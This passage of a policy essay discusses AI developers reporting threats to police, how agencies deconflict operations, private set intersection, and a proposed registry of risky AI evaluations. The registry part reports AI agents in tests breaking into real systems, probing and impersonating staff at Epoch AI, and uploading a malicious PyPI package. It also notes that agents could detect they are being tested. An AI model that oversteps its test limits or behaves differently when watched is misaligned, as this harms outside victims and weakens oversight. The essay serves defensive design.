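| South Korea, reported in December 2026 | A threat against Anthropic's headquarters | Police visited him and found no dangerous materials |

OpenAI made the Brazilian referral and Anthropic made the other three. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) gives a reason to take the San Francisco case seriously. Days after the messages, guards stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby who said that an executive would be killed. In the San Francisco and South Korean cases, the threats were against Anthropic itself, so the company would have suffered much of the harm from failing to report a real threat and had reason to report even without fear of blame.

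These outcomes are weaker evidence about accuracy than they seem. Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, reports that the Florida charge was for making a written threat of a mass shooting. The message that Anthropic passed on is also the alleged crime, so a conviction would confirm that she wrote it but not that she intended to carry out a shooting. Failing to find weapons doesn't show that a report was wrong either, because some people intend violence before they have the means to commit it. A company that counts arrests as successes will therefore be partly measuring its own reports.

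The Brazilian and South Korean cases reached local police through the FBI. Each body in the chain has an even lower threshold for reporting than the developer, because forwarding a report takes almost no effort and holding it back could bring all the blame. The last recipient gets a warning with the FBI's name on it, whether or not the FBI added evidence. Context can also be lost along the way. The Brazilian man's lawyer argues that investigators received the man's questions but not ChatGPT's replies, according to Rijo. The response can be large for something typed to a chatbot. Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026) describes the South Korean case as an international police operation.

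### What wider reporting costs

The number 1 for a false alarm is reasonable for a form that someone files and no one follows up. It is much too low for an armed visit, such as the one in Baltimore County in which police handcuffed a student after an AI system mistook a crisp packet for a gun. Van Dort favours a duty to report, but accepts in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that police at the door can frighten people and the encounter can escalate into serious harm.

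Monitoring reduces users' privacy even when nobody calls the police, because a company can report only what it has read. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues that making developers liable for reporting what people write in private would encourage more surveillance by companies. A person troubled by violent thoughts may also stop writing about them, and then neither the chatbot nor anyone else can steer them towards help. Both harms are easy to leave out of F because they affect users who never appear in a list of referrals.

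The number of reports can grow very large once reporting becomes a legal duty. US law requires online services to report known child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, a national clearing house, and the largest services face fines of up to $850,000 for failing to do so. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a quarter, some 300 times its referrals for violence. The comparison exaggerates what a duty to report threats would do, because possessing this material is itself a crime and software can recognise known images, whereas identifying a threat takes judgement. OpenAI also notes that several reports may concern the same user or image, so the number of people reported may be smaller.

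### Moving the threshold back

Publishing the reporting threshold would let people outside a company argue about it before a disaster. OpenAI has published its wording, though "imminent and credible" could mean a 5% chance to one reviewer and a 60% chance to another. Brinsa found no published threshold at Anthropic. Worked examples would help more than adjectives. A company could, for instance, publish ten invented conversations and the decision it would reach on each. Someone planning an attack might learn from them what not to write, which is a reason to keep the detection methods secret but not the standard.

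Governments could also set the standard themselves. According to Van Dort, US and Canadian law allows a company to report an emergency but doesn't require it to, while the EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to tell the authorities promptly about serious threats to life. Canada's Bill C-34 would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and have crisis protocols for violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026). One advocate told The Canadian Press that the bill's effect would depend on the details. A duty with heavy fines but no clear standard would lead companies to report too readily, as banks have.

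Van Dort's own proposal is more promising. Companies would send serious threats to a tipline, and independent experts would decide which ones the police should see. In the formula, this reduces the harm a false alarm does to everyone else. If screening cut that harm from 19 to 2, the threshold that suits everyone would fall from 2% to 0.3%, and companies could rightly report much earlier. The screeners would need the authority to drop a case without fear of blame, or they would forward everything. They would also hold many private conversations about violence, most of them harmless, so they should have to delete those they dismiss.

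Companies also have milder responses. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation in which a user fixates on seriously harming someone, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Wrongly ending a chat does the user very little harm, so the threshold can be far lower than for calling the police. Ending the chat can't replace a referral, because a person who is planning an attack can carry on without the chatbot.

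A company cannot improve its reporting threshold without feedback on outcomes. Police could tell the company whether each report was new to them, whether they found other evidence of a plan, and whether they wished they had received it sooner. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to any particular figures. The most useful would be the number of referrals by country and the share that police considered credible on evidence other than the chat. Feedback on referrals alone would not reveal threats the company wrongly dismissed, which it normally hears about only if someone dies. It would also have to give a random sample of dismissed cases to new reviewers and publish how often they disagreed with the original decision.

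Legal protection for a reasoned decision not to report would reduce the fear. In the example, removing the blame would raise the reporter's threshold from 0.01% to 0.1%. That is still far below 2%, because the reporter would still ignore the burden its false alarms place on others. Takáts suggested charging banks a fee for each report, which would correct this, but a developer charged for warning the police may hesitate to report a real threat.

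Protecting companies from blame for not reporting could also do harm, because fear of blame is sometimes the only reason a company considers strangers' lives. OpenAI might well have qualified for protection in 2025, since several people had reviewed the account against a written standard. The families in Tumbler Ridge could fairly object that the company wrote that standard itself. Protection should therefore require a company to follow a threshold set by someone else and to record briefly, at the time, what the reviewers saw and why they decided against a report. The record should include any dissent, such as that of the reviewers who wanted to call the police about the June 2025 account.

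## How agencies can check for overlap without revealing their operations

Asking another organisation about an alert can show whether their operations overlap, but the question reveals what the asker is watching, and the answer can reveal a secret operation. American counterterrorism has suffered because agencies didn't share enough information with each other, and also because an inquiry revealed too much to a suspect.

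The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report found that US agencies shared information only with people who could show a need to know it. Officials risked punishment for sharing too much, but not for sharing too little. Banks have the opposite incentive, since they can be penalized for failing to report. The commission wanted a network for sharing information across agencies. It also proposed separating the contents of each report from its sources and methods as soon as it was written, so that the contents could be shared more widely. This protects sources, but it also makes circular reporting easier.

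In September 2009 the FBI was secretly watching Najibullah Zazi, an airport shuttle driver from Colorado who later admitted planning to bomb the New York subway. New York police detectives asked an imam, Ahmad Afzali, about him. In a phone call that investigators recorded, Afzali told Zazi, "They asked me about you guys." According to Fox News' *Complaint Suggests NYPD Misstepped in Terror Probe*, the criminal complaint suggested the police had acted without the FBI's knowledge. At least one of the detectives worked for a division independent of the FBI's terrorism task force. Investigators may also have alerted Zazi by towing and searching his rental car.

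ABC News' *FBI Arrests Three Men in Terror Plot that Targeted New York* reported that the FBI moved in much earlier than it had wanted. It arrested Zazi, his father and Afzali, and the first charges were only for lying to the FBI, according to the Justice Department's *Three Arrested in Ongoing Terror Investigation*. One official told ABC News that the police had been specifically asked not to reveal the investigation. If so, part of the police department already knew about it, and telling the department more would not have helped. Before they spoke to anyone, the detectives needed to know that another agency was interested in Zazi and whom to call.

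### How police avoid running into each other

Undercover officers from two agencies can turn up at the same drug deal and take each other for criminals. American police try to prevent this with event deconfliction, which compares planned operations to find those close together in place and time. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Officer Safety Event Deconfliction Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) explains how it works.

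An officer planning a raid, a surveillance operation or an undercover purchase submits the place, the time and a contact. Some officers enter these details themselves, and others phone a watch centre that is staffed around the clock. Mapping software checks the location, and the system then looks for other operations nearby at the same time. If it finds one, it gives the conflict a number and notifies both officers. Each learns the other's name, agency and phone number, but nothing about the case. They must talk before either goes ahead, but they decide how much to say. An undated Justice Department leaflet gives an example from Minnesota, where two task forces had planned drug purchases in the same apartment building.

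Three systems, RISSafe, Case Explorer and SAFETNet, check for overlapping operations. When an officer enters an operation in one, it automatically queries the other two, so agencies don't have to agree on a single database. The Office of National Drug Control Policy's *High Intensity Drug Trafficking Areas Program 2026 Report to Congress* (2025) covers 33 regional drug enforcement programmes, of which 15 use Case Explorer, nine use RISSafe and nine use SAFETNet.

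Conflicts are common. A Michigan user quoted on HIDTA's *Case Explorer* page reported checking more than 18,000 events in 2020 and finding more than 1,000 valid conflicts, or about 1 in 18. W/B HIDTA's *Performance Metrics 2025* (2026) lists 1,950 event deconflictions by the Washington and Baltimore programme in 2025. RISSafe had flagged more than 555,000 events as possible conflicts by 2024, according to a letter published by Senator Whitehouse's office (2024).

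These figures are hard to compare. The Justice Department leaflet gives more than 100,000 conflicts among some 300,000 operations in RISSafe, about six times the Michigan rate. RISSafe may use looser criteria for a match, or Michigan may have discarded more false matches before counting. None of the figures shows how many operations would have ended badly without a warning. The programme that runs RISSafe and many other services has received $44 million a year since 2023, according to a funding letter from Representative Vasquez's office.

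### What auditors found

A deconfliction system can find only the operations that people enter. *Coordination of Investigations by Department of Justice Violent Crime Task Forces*, an audit by the Justice Department's inspector general, counted 84 American cities with at least two federal violent crime task forces in 2005. The department did not require these task forces, except for anti-gang units, to check their operations against each other.

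*A Joint Review of Law Enforcement Cooperation on the Southwest Border* (DOJ OIG and DHS OIG, 2019) provides the best evidence on how agents use these systems. The inspectors surveyed agents of the FBI and of Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), which investigates many of the same crimes. Of the 980 who replied, 37% had experienced at least one failure of cooperation in the previous three years. Twenty-nine agents reported incidents in which officers had mistaken agents for criminals. Only a third of the agents surveyed replied, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to do so, so the true share who experienced a failure could be lower than 37%.

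Even agents who followed the rules could fail to detect each other's operations. HSI and the FBI used the same system with different settings, and nobody had noticed. HSI entered its operations the day before and kept the entries for 24 hours, while the FBI kept its own for at least six months. In one case, FBI agents raided a home that HSI had already raided. The residents showed them the HSI agents' business cards, and the FBI paid about $3,000 for the damage.

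Almost half of the agents the inspectors interviewed did not know of any written deconfliction policy. Some deliberately kept cases out of the systems. FBI agents investigating corruption, for example, feared that a suspect might be a police officer with access to the database, so they sometimes used a more discreet coordination centre.

Failures also made agents less willing to cooperate. Of the 363 agents who reported a failure, 207 had lost trust in the other agency, and lack of trust was the most common reason for not sharing information. Training might help, but disputes can delay it. HSI and the Drug Enforcement Administration agreed on two joint courses in 2021, but a later audit found the courses still unfinished because the agencies disagreed about their content, according to HSToday's *GAO*.

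### Comparing lists without showing them

The corruption investigators had a good reason to distrust a shared database. An intelligence service would have an even stronger reason not to give a developer its list of targets. Private set intersection lets two parties find the entries their lists share without showing each other the rest.

Hashing the entries before sharing them does not reliably hide them. A hash function turns any text into a number that cannot be directly turned back into the text, but the older system of internet addresses, IPv4, has only about 4.3 billion possible addresses. Anyone who received a list of hashed addresses could hash all 4.3 billion and look up the matches.

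In a better method, each side uses a secret number. Suppose an agency is investigating servers A and B while a developer is using servers B and C in a test. A public rule turns A into 2, B into 3 and C into 6. The agency and the developer secretly choose the powers 3 and 5, respectively. Both keep only the remainder after dividing by 23, so 3³ = 27 becomes 4.

| Entry | Starting number | After the owner's secret power | After both secret powers |
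|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's server A | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Agency's server B | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Developer's server B | 3 | 13 | 12 |
| Developer's server C | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The agency sends 8 and 4 to the developer, which raises them to the fifth power and returns 16 and 12 in the same order. The developer also sends 13 and 2, which the agency cubes to get 12 and 8. Server B becomes 12 whichever power is applied first, because (x³)⁵ = (x⁵)³. The agency sees 12 on both lists and knows it came from its own second entry. It doesn't learn about server C, and the developer doesn't learn which servers the agency is investigating, or even that there was a match. In practice the numbers have to be enormous, because with a number as small as 23 anyone could find the secret powers by trying them all.

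Each side still learns how long the other's list is, unless the other side pads its list with dummy entries. A dishonest participant can also add guesses to its own list to see whether they match entries on the other's. Limits on queries prevent broad searches but not targeted guesses. If the developer allows one query of 1,000 addresses a day, going through all 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses would take almost 12,000 years, but someone who suspects a particular company with 256 addresses can check them all in one query.

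Some newer methods work for larger groups. Over-threshold protocols reveal an entry only if it appears on a minimum number of lists, so several companies could find an address that had attacked at least three of them. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) tested such a protocol on data from a Canadian intrusion detection programme. Its security proof assumes that participants follow the protocol and that the computer combining their data does not collude with any of them.

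*Multi-Party Private Set Intersection from Intersection-Gated Oblivious Pseudorandom Function* (2026) presents a method that protects against participants who break the protocol, as long as two designated parties do not collude. Its tests included 15 parties with about 262,000 entries each, so the method could handle a realistic group of oversight bodies. But the variants that reveal only the number of matches do not yet have this protection, because they store entries in a kind of table where the position of one entry can leak information about others.

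Most methods also find only exact matches. Two bodies that recorded the same event a few seconds apart would find nothing in common unless they first rounded the times. *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (2026) describes a method that can find near matches, but only if the entries are spread out in certain ways. How badly it would perform on other data is still unknown. The method also relies on participants to follow the rules.

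The method hides the entries that don't match, but an agency may worry most about revealing the one that does. If the developer also learned the result, it would know that someone was investigating one of its servers, and better mathematics can't prevent that. Intelligence services would probably accept only a one-sided check like the one in the example, where only the agency learns of the overlap and then decides whether to call.

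### When the warning does not reach the person about to act

The United States and Russia were both bombing Syria in 2015 when they agreed on flight safety rules and a telephone line between their headquarters. On 17 September 2016, officers of the American-led coalition used the line to announce a strike near Deir ez-Zor but gave the wrong location. The coalition then hit Syrian government troops it had mistaken for Islamic State fighters. A US military investigation found that a Russian officer had phoned during the attack but waited to speak to his usual contact. His message took 27 minutes to get through, and 15 of the 37 strikes took place in that time.

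A caller can also get a wrong answer over the line. In February 2018 a hostile force approached a base near Khasham that American troops shared with Syrian allies. Russian officers told the Americans that the force was not theirs. American aircraft attacked it and killed Russian mercenaries. The officers may not have known about the mercenaries or may not have wanted to acknowledge them, and the Americans could not tell which.

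An accurate and timely warning can still fail to reach the people with the weapons. On 1 April 2024 Israeli drones killed seven aid workers from the charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza. DFAT's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024), which the retired Australian air chief marshal Mark Binskin wrote for his government, describes very thorough coordination beforehand. The charity had given an Israeli liaison office details of its vehicles and route, along with photographs of its staff. The office translated the plan and sent it to the army's Southern Command. But the details of the convoy's movements were in an annex that the command distributed hours after the main order, and those details never reached the brigade or the drone operator.

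During the journey, a guard on one of the aid trucks fired into the air. The plan had not mentioned armed guards, and brigade officers concluded that Hamas had hijacked the convoy. They asked the liaison office about the gunmen. The office couldn't reach the convoy, so it contacted the charity's headquarters in the United States, which sent a WhatsApp message to a worker in Gaza. These exchanges seem to have continued after the first missile struck. The charity's logos on the vehicle roofs were invisible to the drones at night.

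The divisional commander had already refused a strike at a warehouse and forbidden further strikes around aid convoys that night. Brigade staff decided that the order no longer applied once the cars had left. They hit three cars in four minutes without making a new identification before hitting the second and third, which broke the army's own rules. Better coordination would not have been enough, because officers also disregarded an order that should have protected the convoy.

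World Central Kitchen called the strikes a direct attack and asked for an independent investigation. Binskin concluded that Israel's military, the IDF, had not knowingly targeted the charity, though he had no power to compel evidence. The IDF (2024) published its findings within four days, but Binskin noted that its statement left out the failure to pass on the plan. The IDF set up a new coordination cell, but according to Just Security, this did little to reassure the charity. Binskin recommended live communication with aid workers, markings visible to drones at night, and sharing the vehicles' positions.

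### A registry for AI tests

These cases suggest how a registry of AI tests might work. A tester would enter each risky evaluation before starting it, and nobody could browse the entries. A company that noticed suspicious activity would submit what it had seen, and if that matched an entry, the company would be given someone to call.

| Field | Contents | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Network addresses, accounts, server names, storage locations and distinctive text used in the test | Nobody; the registry only compares them with a query |
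| Times | Start, planned end and actual end | Anyone with a match |
| Contact | A number that someone answers day and night, with authority to stop the test | Anyone with a match |
| Limits | What the agent may touch, and whether it should have internet access | Anyone with a match |
| Operators | The developer, the model, and any contractor that built the test | Auditors, and others if the owner agrees |
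| Signature | Proof of who made the entry and when | Anyone with a match |

Software at the edge of the test network should register new addresses and accounts automatically, since an escaped agent may use machines that nobody expected. The register would still miss some of the agent's activity, but fixed identifiers such as server names could help. In July 2026, Hugging Face's investigators found the name of an OpenAI server, which would have produced a match if OpenAI had registered it.

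Such a registry could also have helped in October 2026, when agents in an evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated staff, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. The agents did not access any private data. If Trajectory Labs had registered their addresses, Epoch AI could have found a contact by submitting a few lines from its server log.

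Contractors belong in the registry because the same fault can affect several of their clients. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular, which had helped run Anthropic's evaluations, was also behind tests in which OpenAI's and Meta's models broke into real systems. Irregular attributed the incidents at all three companies to the same problem with the test environment and declined to say whether other clients had been affected. A contractor field would let an auditor find every test that used the same environment and warn the tests' owners on the day the fault first came to light.

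The tester would need to digitally sign each entry with a secret key, so that others can use the matching public key to check that the entry came from the tester and that nobody has changed it. The agent must not have access to the secret key. The registry should also add its own time stamp and prevent anyone from deleting old versions, so that a developer cannot invent a record of an authorised test after an attack.

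Developers, vetted security teams and government agencies could query the registry directly, and smaller organisations could do so through a national cyber agency. A query would have to include an exact identifier and when the asker saw it. Someone with a server log could easily provide both, but the requirement would make casual searching harder. As in the police model, the reply would give a name, a number and a reference.

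Secret investigations should stay out of the registry. An agency could keep its own list and compare it privately with the registry before probing a machine. In the invented case, the agency would have discovered that the cloud machines belonged to a test and could have called the developer instead of setting off the developer's monitor. If the agency had probed anyway, the developer would have learned nothing from the check.

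Each entry needs one expiry date for its active status and a later one for its searchable record. A test should stop counting as active at its planned end unless the tester renews it, because someone checking the entry could otherwise mistake a real attack for an old test. The record should remain searchable for at least a year, since Anthropic found incidents in July that dated from April. A common retention period would also avoid the mismatch that led the FBI to a home HSI had already raided.

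Auditors would check whether the registry was complete by picking recent tests from developers' own records and looking for those tests in the registry. They could also call contacts at random, including at three in the morning, and time how long it took to reach someone who could stop a test. Every query should leave a log entry so that auditors can spot anyone fishing for information. Auditors should publish the number of matches and how many of them changed what someone did, which the police figures don't show.

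The experience in Gaza suggests putting the check where people make decisions. A notice sent to a company's head office may never reach the engineer on call. When security software raises a serious alert, it could automatically query the registry and show the result beside the alert. It would also have to show when the registry was unavailable.

### Impostors, thieves and spoiled tests

An attacker could match a registry entry by taking over a machine that a registered test was using, or by bribing someone to register a false test. The company in the earlier example sees 20 intrusions, of which 18 are attacks and 2 are stray tests. If the registry recognises 80% of stray tests and 1% of attacks match an entry, an average of 1.6 tests and 0.18 attacks will match, so a match will come from a test about 90% of the time. If 10% of attacks match instead, the average rises to 1.8 attacks, and a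 match will be slightly more likely to come from an attack than from a test.

The defenders should therefore never let traffic in because of a match. They should keep blocking it and use the match only to decide whom to call and whether to hold back an accusation. An impostor would then gain little more than a delay in being blamed.

The defenders can also test the claim by asking the registered contact to stop the traffic for a minute that the defenders choose. If an attacker's traffic would stop by chance in 5% of minutes, a pause on request is up to 20 times as likely from a tester who controls the traffic as from an attacker. Two such pauses are up to 400 times as likely if chance pauses are independent. A tester who can't stop the traffic has lost control of the test, which the defenders also need to know.

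The registry would attract thieves, since a list of tests could reveal which models a developer was working on and which machines it trusted an agent to attack. An AI agent that read the registry might learn that it was in a test and behave better than usual. Keeping the registry off networks that test agents can reach would reduce this risk, as would storing the identifiers in a form that is useless without a key held elsewhere. Test descriptions could stay with the tests' owners, as case details do in the police systems. A thief might still learn who was testing and when. Developers with especially sensitive projects could run private matching services, though defenders would then have to query each of those too.

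Warning defenders can spoil a test of whether they notice an intrusion, but most AI evaluations measure something else. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack rather than how well Hugging Face could respond, so telling Hugging Face about the test would have interfered little with the measurement.

For a test of the defenders themselves, the registry could keep the entry sealed until someone submitted a matching observation. The defenders would have no advance warning, so the tester could still measure how long they took to notice. The match would affect only what they did afterwards. To measure their response as well, the tester could arrange for the registry's reply to go first to one senior person at the company, who would let the exercise continue but step in before anyone called the police or struck back. That person and a deputy would both have to be reachable throughout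 the test.

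## Alert levels, waiting times and cancellation

Querying a registry or phoning a tester takes minutes, and a monitor or agency has to decide what to do in the meantime. Acting at full force may trigger responses from others, but doing nothing may let a real attack continue. The US missile warning system has dealt with this problem for decades, because its sensors regularly pick up things that look like missiles.

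### Three levels of missile warning

Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the US missile attack warning system after a run of false alarms. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes four command posts that watched for an attack, including NORAD (the joint US and Canadian air defence command), Strategic Air Command (SAC, which ran the bombers) and the Pentagon's command centre. When something suspicious appeared, the command posts held one of three kinds of conference.

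| Conference | Who takes part | What it leads to | Number from January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | A check of the data | 3,850 |
| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | First steps to help forces survive an attack | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | Decisions about a response | None, then or earlier |

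Duty officers held about seven conferences a day. Of the 3,850 conferences, only 147 concerned a possible threat to North America, and four, or about 1 in 960, went to the second level, a threat assessment. Because first-level conferences caused so little disruption, the military could use very sensitive sensors. Two of the four threat assessments began with real objects: a falling piece of a rocket, which a radar misidentified as a missile, and a Soviet training launch. The other two began with bad data inside the warning system.

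The system also relied on two physically different kinds of sensor. Satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile itself. Something that fools one is unlikely to fool the other. According to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, a radar in Greenland reported dozens of missiles in 1960 when the moon rose over Norway, but the moon doesn't look like a burning rocket motor to a heat sensor. Two such sensors corroborate each other much better than two language models reading the same log. For an AI incident, the nearest equivalent might be comparing the victim's server logs with the developer's record of what its agent did.

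Waiting for the second sensor takes time, though. Land-based missiles took about 30 minutes to reach their targets, and radars detected them several minutes after satellites did. Missiles from submarines could arrive sooner.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that the Pentagon now wants AI to combine satellite, radar and other data. This could help operators dismiss false alarms faster. But if one program interprets both the satellite and the radar data, a mistake in it could look like agreement between two sensors, so operators would still need to see the raw readings.

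### How the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 ended

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's computers showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into the live warning system. UPI (2019) identifies that person as a lieutenant colonel, while the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says it was a technician. The computers sent the simulated attack on to the rest of the command network. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not on board.

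Within minutes, officers had checked the raw satellite data and contacted the radar sites, and neither showed an attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The false data had entered the system after the sensors, so having two kinds of sensor did not prevent the alarm. It did help to end the alarm, because officers could check the sensors without going through the computer that was wrong. The Union of Concerned Scientists adds that relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm, so people doubted the warning from the start. In a crisis, they might have been more likely to believe it.

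The next false alarms came from a faulty chip. NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them a message in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some zeros with 2s at random. On 28 May 1980 this lasted six seconds and nobody acted on it.

At about 2.26 am on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller nevertheless sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. When the display cleared, the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board. The president's command plane taxied into position and waited, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*.

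More false launches then appeared at SAC and the Pentagon. Officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed nothing and the numbers didn't fit any plausible attack and differed between command posts.

At the end of the incident, the Pentagon's duty officer raised the alert level by calling a threat assessment conference, to make sure everyone knew that there was no threat. A conference at that level automatically set off preparations, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was wrong.

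Three days later NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault. The fault reappeared, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. Engineers had changed the software to catch a repeat, but the modified software did not immediately detect the error, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to President Jimmy Carter.

Several of the repairs would suit any network of monitors. NORAD gave its test message a different format from a real warning. It also installed a display that let its own staff see what it was sending to the other posts, which they previously couldn't. SAC's duty officer had been instructed to alert the crews at any sign of an attack. After the change, the officer had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data first under most conditions.

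Hart and Goldwater did not think the country had come close to nuclear war. They thought it was prudent to start the bombers' engines, because the bombers would have had only minutes to escape. Time reported that the defence secretary, Harold Brown, told Carter there was "no chance" that ambiguous computer data would lead to an irretrievable step. A few false alarms are not enough evidence for that much certainty. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, was disturbed by what he saw as complacency.

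The senators also questioned whether the controllers, who seemed confused once they knew the data were wrong, would have recognised a real attack that followed a burst of false data. They found that management of the system was split among four commands and that a typical upgrade took five to seven years. They still wanted the people who judged whether an attack was happening to remain separate from those who would respond.

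### What a hold does to a loop

SAC's new comparison worked as a short hold, a fixed waiting time before an alert can trigger the next, more serious step. A hold lowers the loop gain only if someone uses the time to check alerts and cancel the false ones.

In the earlier example of two nervous bodies, A and B, the loop gain was 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, so alerts multiplied without limit. If each body cancels half of the alerts before they can affect the other:

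loop gain = (1.2 × 0.5) × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27

One outside alert now leads to an average of about 1.4 alerts at A. If only one body introduces a hold, the gain is 0.54, which is still stable. Cancelling 4% of alerts on each link would bring the gain just below 1, and one outside alert would then lead to more than 200 at A.

The cancellations depend on staff having time to check alerts. Suppose the staff at each body can check 20 alerts an hour and cancel half of those they check. If 20 alerts arrive in an hour, they cancel 50%. If 400 arrive, they cancel 2.5%, and the loop gain rises back to about 1.03. Holds therefore work well only early in a chain of alerts, before far more arrive than staff can check.

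If the hold on an alert runs out before anyone has checked it, sending it through automatically lets the flood of alerts continue, while letting it lapse may leave a real attack unnoticed. A better rule is to pass it to another person, marked as unchecked, with no automatic action attached.

### How long to wait

A real attack does harm while everyone waits. Let p be the probability that the alert is right, h the harm a real attack does per minute, and t the length of the hold in minutes. Let F be the harm of taking the next step by mistake, and c the share of false alerts that staff cancel during the hold. Compared with acting at once, waiting costs an average of p × h × t and saves (1 − p) × c × F. The hold is worth having when:

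t < c × F × (1 − p) ÷ (p × h)

Suppose that an attack does 1 unit of harm per minute, that disabling a cloud company's machines by mistake does 10 units, and that staff can cancel half of the false alerts within ten minutes. A single alert from the monitor in the first example has a 0.9% chance of being right, which puts the limit at about 555 minutes, so a ten-minute hold is easily worthwhile. When two independent monitors agree, the chance rises to 45% and the limit falls to about 6 minutes, so a ten-minute hold would do more harm than good.

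The best length depends on how fast people can check. If they clear false alerts at a steady rate r, meaning that a fraction r of those remaining goes each minute, they should stop waiting when another minute would cost as much as it saves:

best hold = ln(r × F × (1 − p) ÷ (p × h)) ÷ r

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Clearing half in ten minutes corresponds to a rate of about 0.069, which gives a best hold of about 63 minutes for the single alert. For the two independent alerts the result is negative, so the body should act at once.

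Harm rarely happens at a steady rate. When a Claude model uploaded its malicious package to PyPI, 15 systems ran it in the hour or so before PyPI removed it, an average of about one every four minutes. But a program that wipes a company's files might finish in two minutes, and a response held for ten minutes would then protect nothing. An attacker who knows how long the hold lasts can also plan to finish within it.

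The usual solution is to take a reversible step immediately, such as blocking one address, and delay only the drastic one. SAC started its bombers' engines but kept the planes on the ground. Even a reversible step can alarm those who see it. Soviet observers of an American bomber base that night might well have wondered why the engines were running.

### Staggered thresholds on the power grid

Electrical engineers use waiting times to keep a response small. When a cable short-circuits, the breaker nearest the fault opens first. The next breaker up the line waits a little longer and opens only if the fault is still there, so a street loses power instead of a town. This works because engineers set the delays for the whole network together.

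Nobody had done the same for the data centres of northern Virginia. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a high-voltage line. The controls kept switching the line back on, which is sensible because many faults clear by themselves, but this one was permanent. The *Incident Review* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, records six faults in 82 seconds. Each made the voltage dip for less than a tenth of a second.

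Many data centres had a rule to switch to backup power after three voltage dips within a minute and stay there until someone reconnected them by hand. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls this "3 strikes you're out". The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand disconnected at once, out of some 1,500 lost in all. The grid's own equipment had disconnected none of it. With less power flowing, the voltage rose, and operators had to bring it down.

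The line's controls and the data centres' rule each made sense, but together they turned one broken part into a regional disturbance. Coordinated trading halts must stop all trading at the same moment, because traders can otherwise move to a market that is still open, but on a power grid it is dangerous if everyone disconnects at once.

NERC's timings show that no more than four dips fell within any one minute. If the owners of those 1,260 megawatts had divided them equally among thresholds of three, four, five and six dips, a quarter would have left the grid at the third dip and another quarter at the fourth, while the remaining 630 megawatts would have stayed on. But owners have little reason to volunteer for the higher thresholds, because their equipment would have to cope with more dips.

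A larger failure followed on 22 July 2026. PJM, which runs the grid in that region, reported that data centres using 2,970 megawatts disconnected after a single fault. This raised the voltage, which caused others using 1,099 megawatts to disconnect too, or about 0.37 megawatts for each one lost in the first wave. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, slightly less than the sum of the two waves. If the first group's exit still pushed the voltage past the next group's limit, staggering wouldn't have been enough, and the data centres would also have had to tolerate a wider range of voltages. Federal regulators have ordered NERC to write binding standards, but PJM doesn't expect the part on staying connected through such disturbances until 2027.

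Companies that buy the same security product may well leave it on the same default settings. If a hundred of them subscribe to one feed of alerts and their software cuts off a cloud provider at the third alert, all hundred will cut it off at the same time, and the provider's innocent customers will lose service. With staggered thresholds, each company would immediately block the suspicious address on its own servers. The developer would then have, say, ten minutes to stop its agent. If the traffic continued, the cloud provider would isolate the machine. No one would block the provider itself unless that failed.

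### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, Omnilert's system for detecting guns in camera images flagged a student outside Kenwood High School in Maryland. He was eating crisps with friends after football practice. People checked the alert quickly and correctly, but armed police still came. Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times, and The Baltimore Banner quoted the state education inspector general's count of who received the alert.

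| Time | What happened | Whom the message reached |
|---|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | Omnilert sent the alert | Five school staff and ten people in the police department |
| 7.05–7.06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police representative reviewed it and cancelled it | The people who had received the alert, according to Omnilert |
| 7.17 pm | The principal reported the alert | The school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours |
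| 7.23 pm | The first police officer arrived | The officer was responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The inspector general found that the principal had opened the alert from a text message and paused the video to enlarge the image. On a phone, this could cause someone to miss the text announcing the cancellation. The principal told investigators that they noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds. School staff outside the safety office received alerts only for their information, but nothing stopped them from acting on one.

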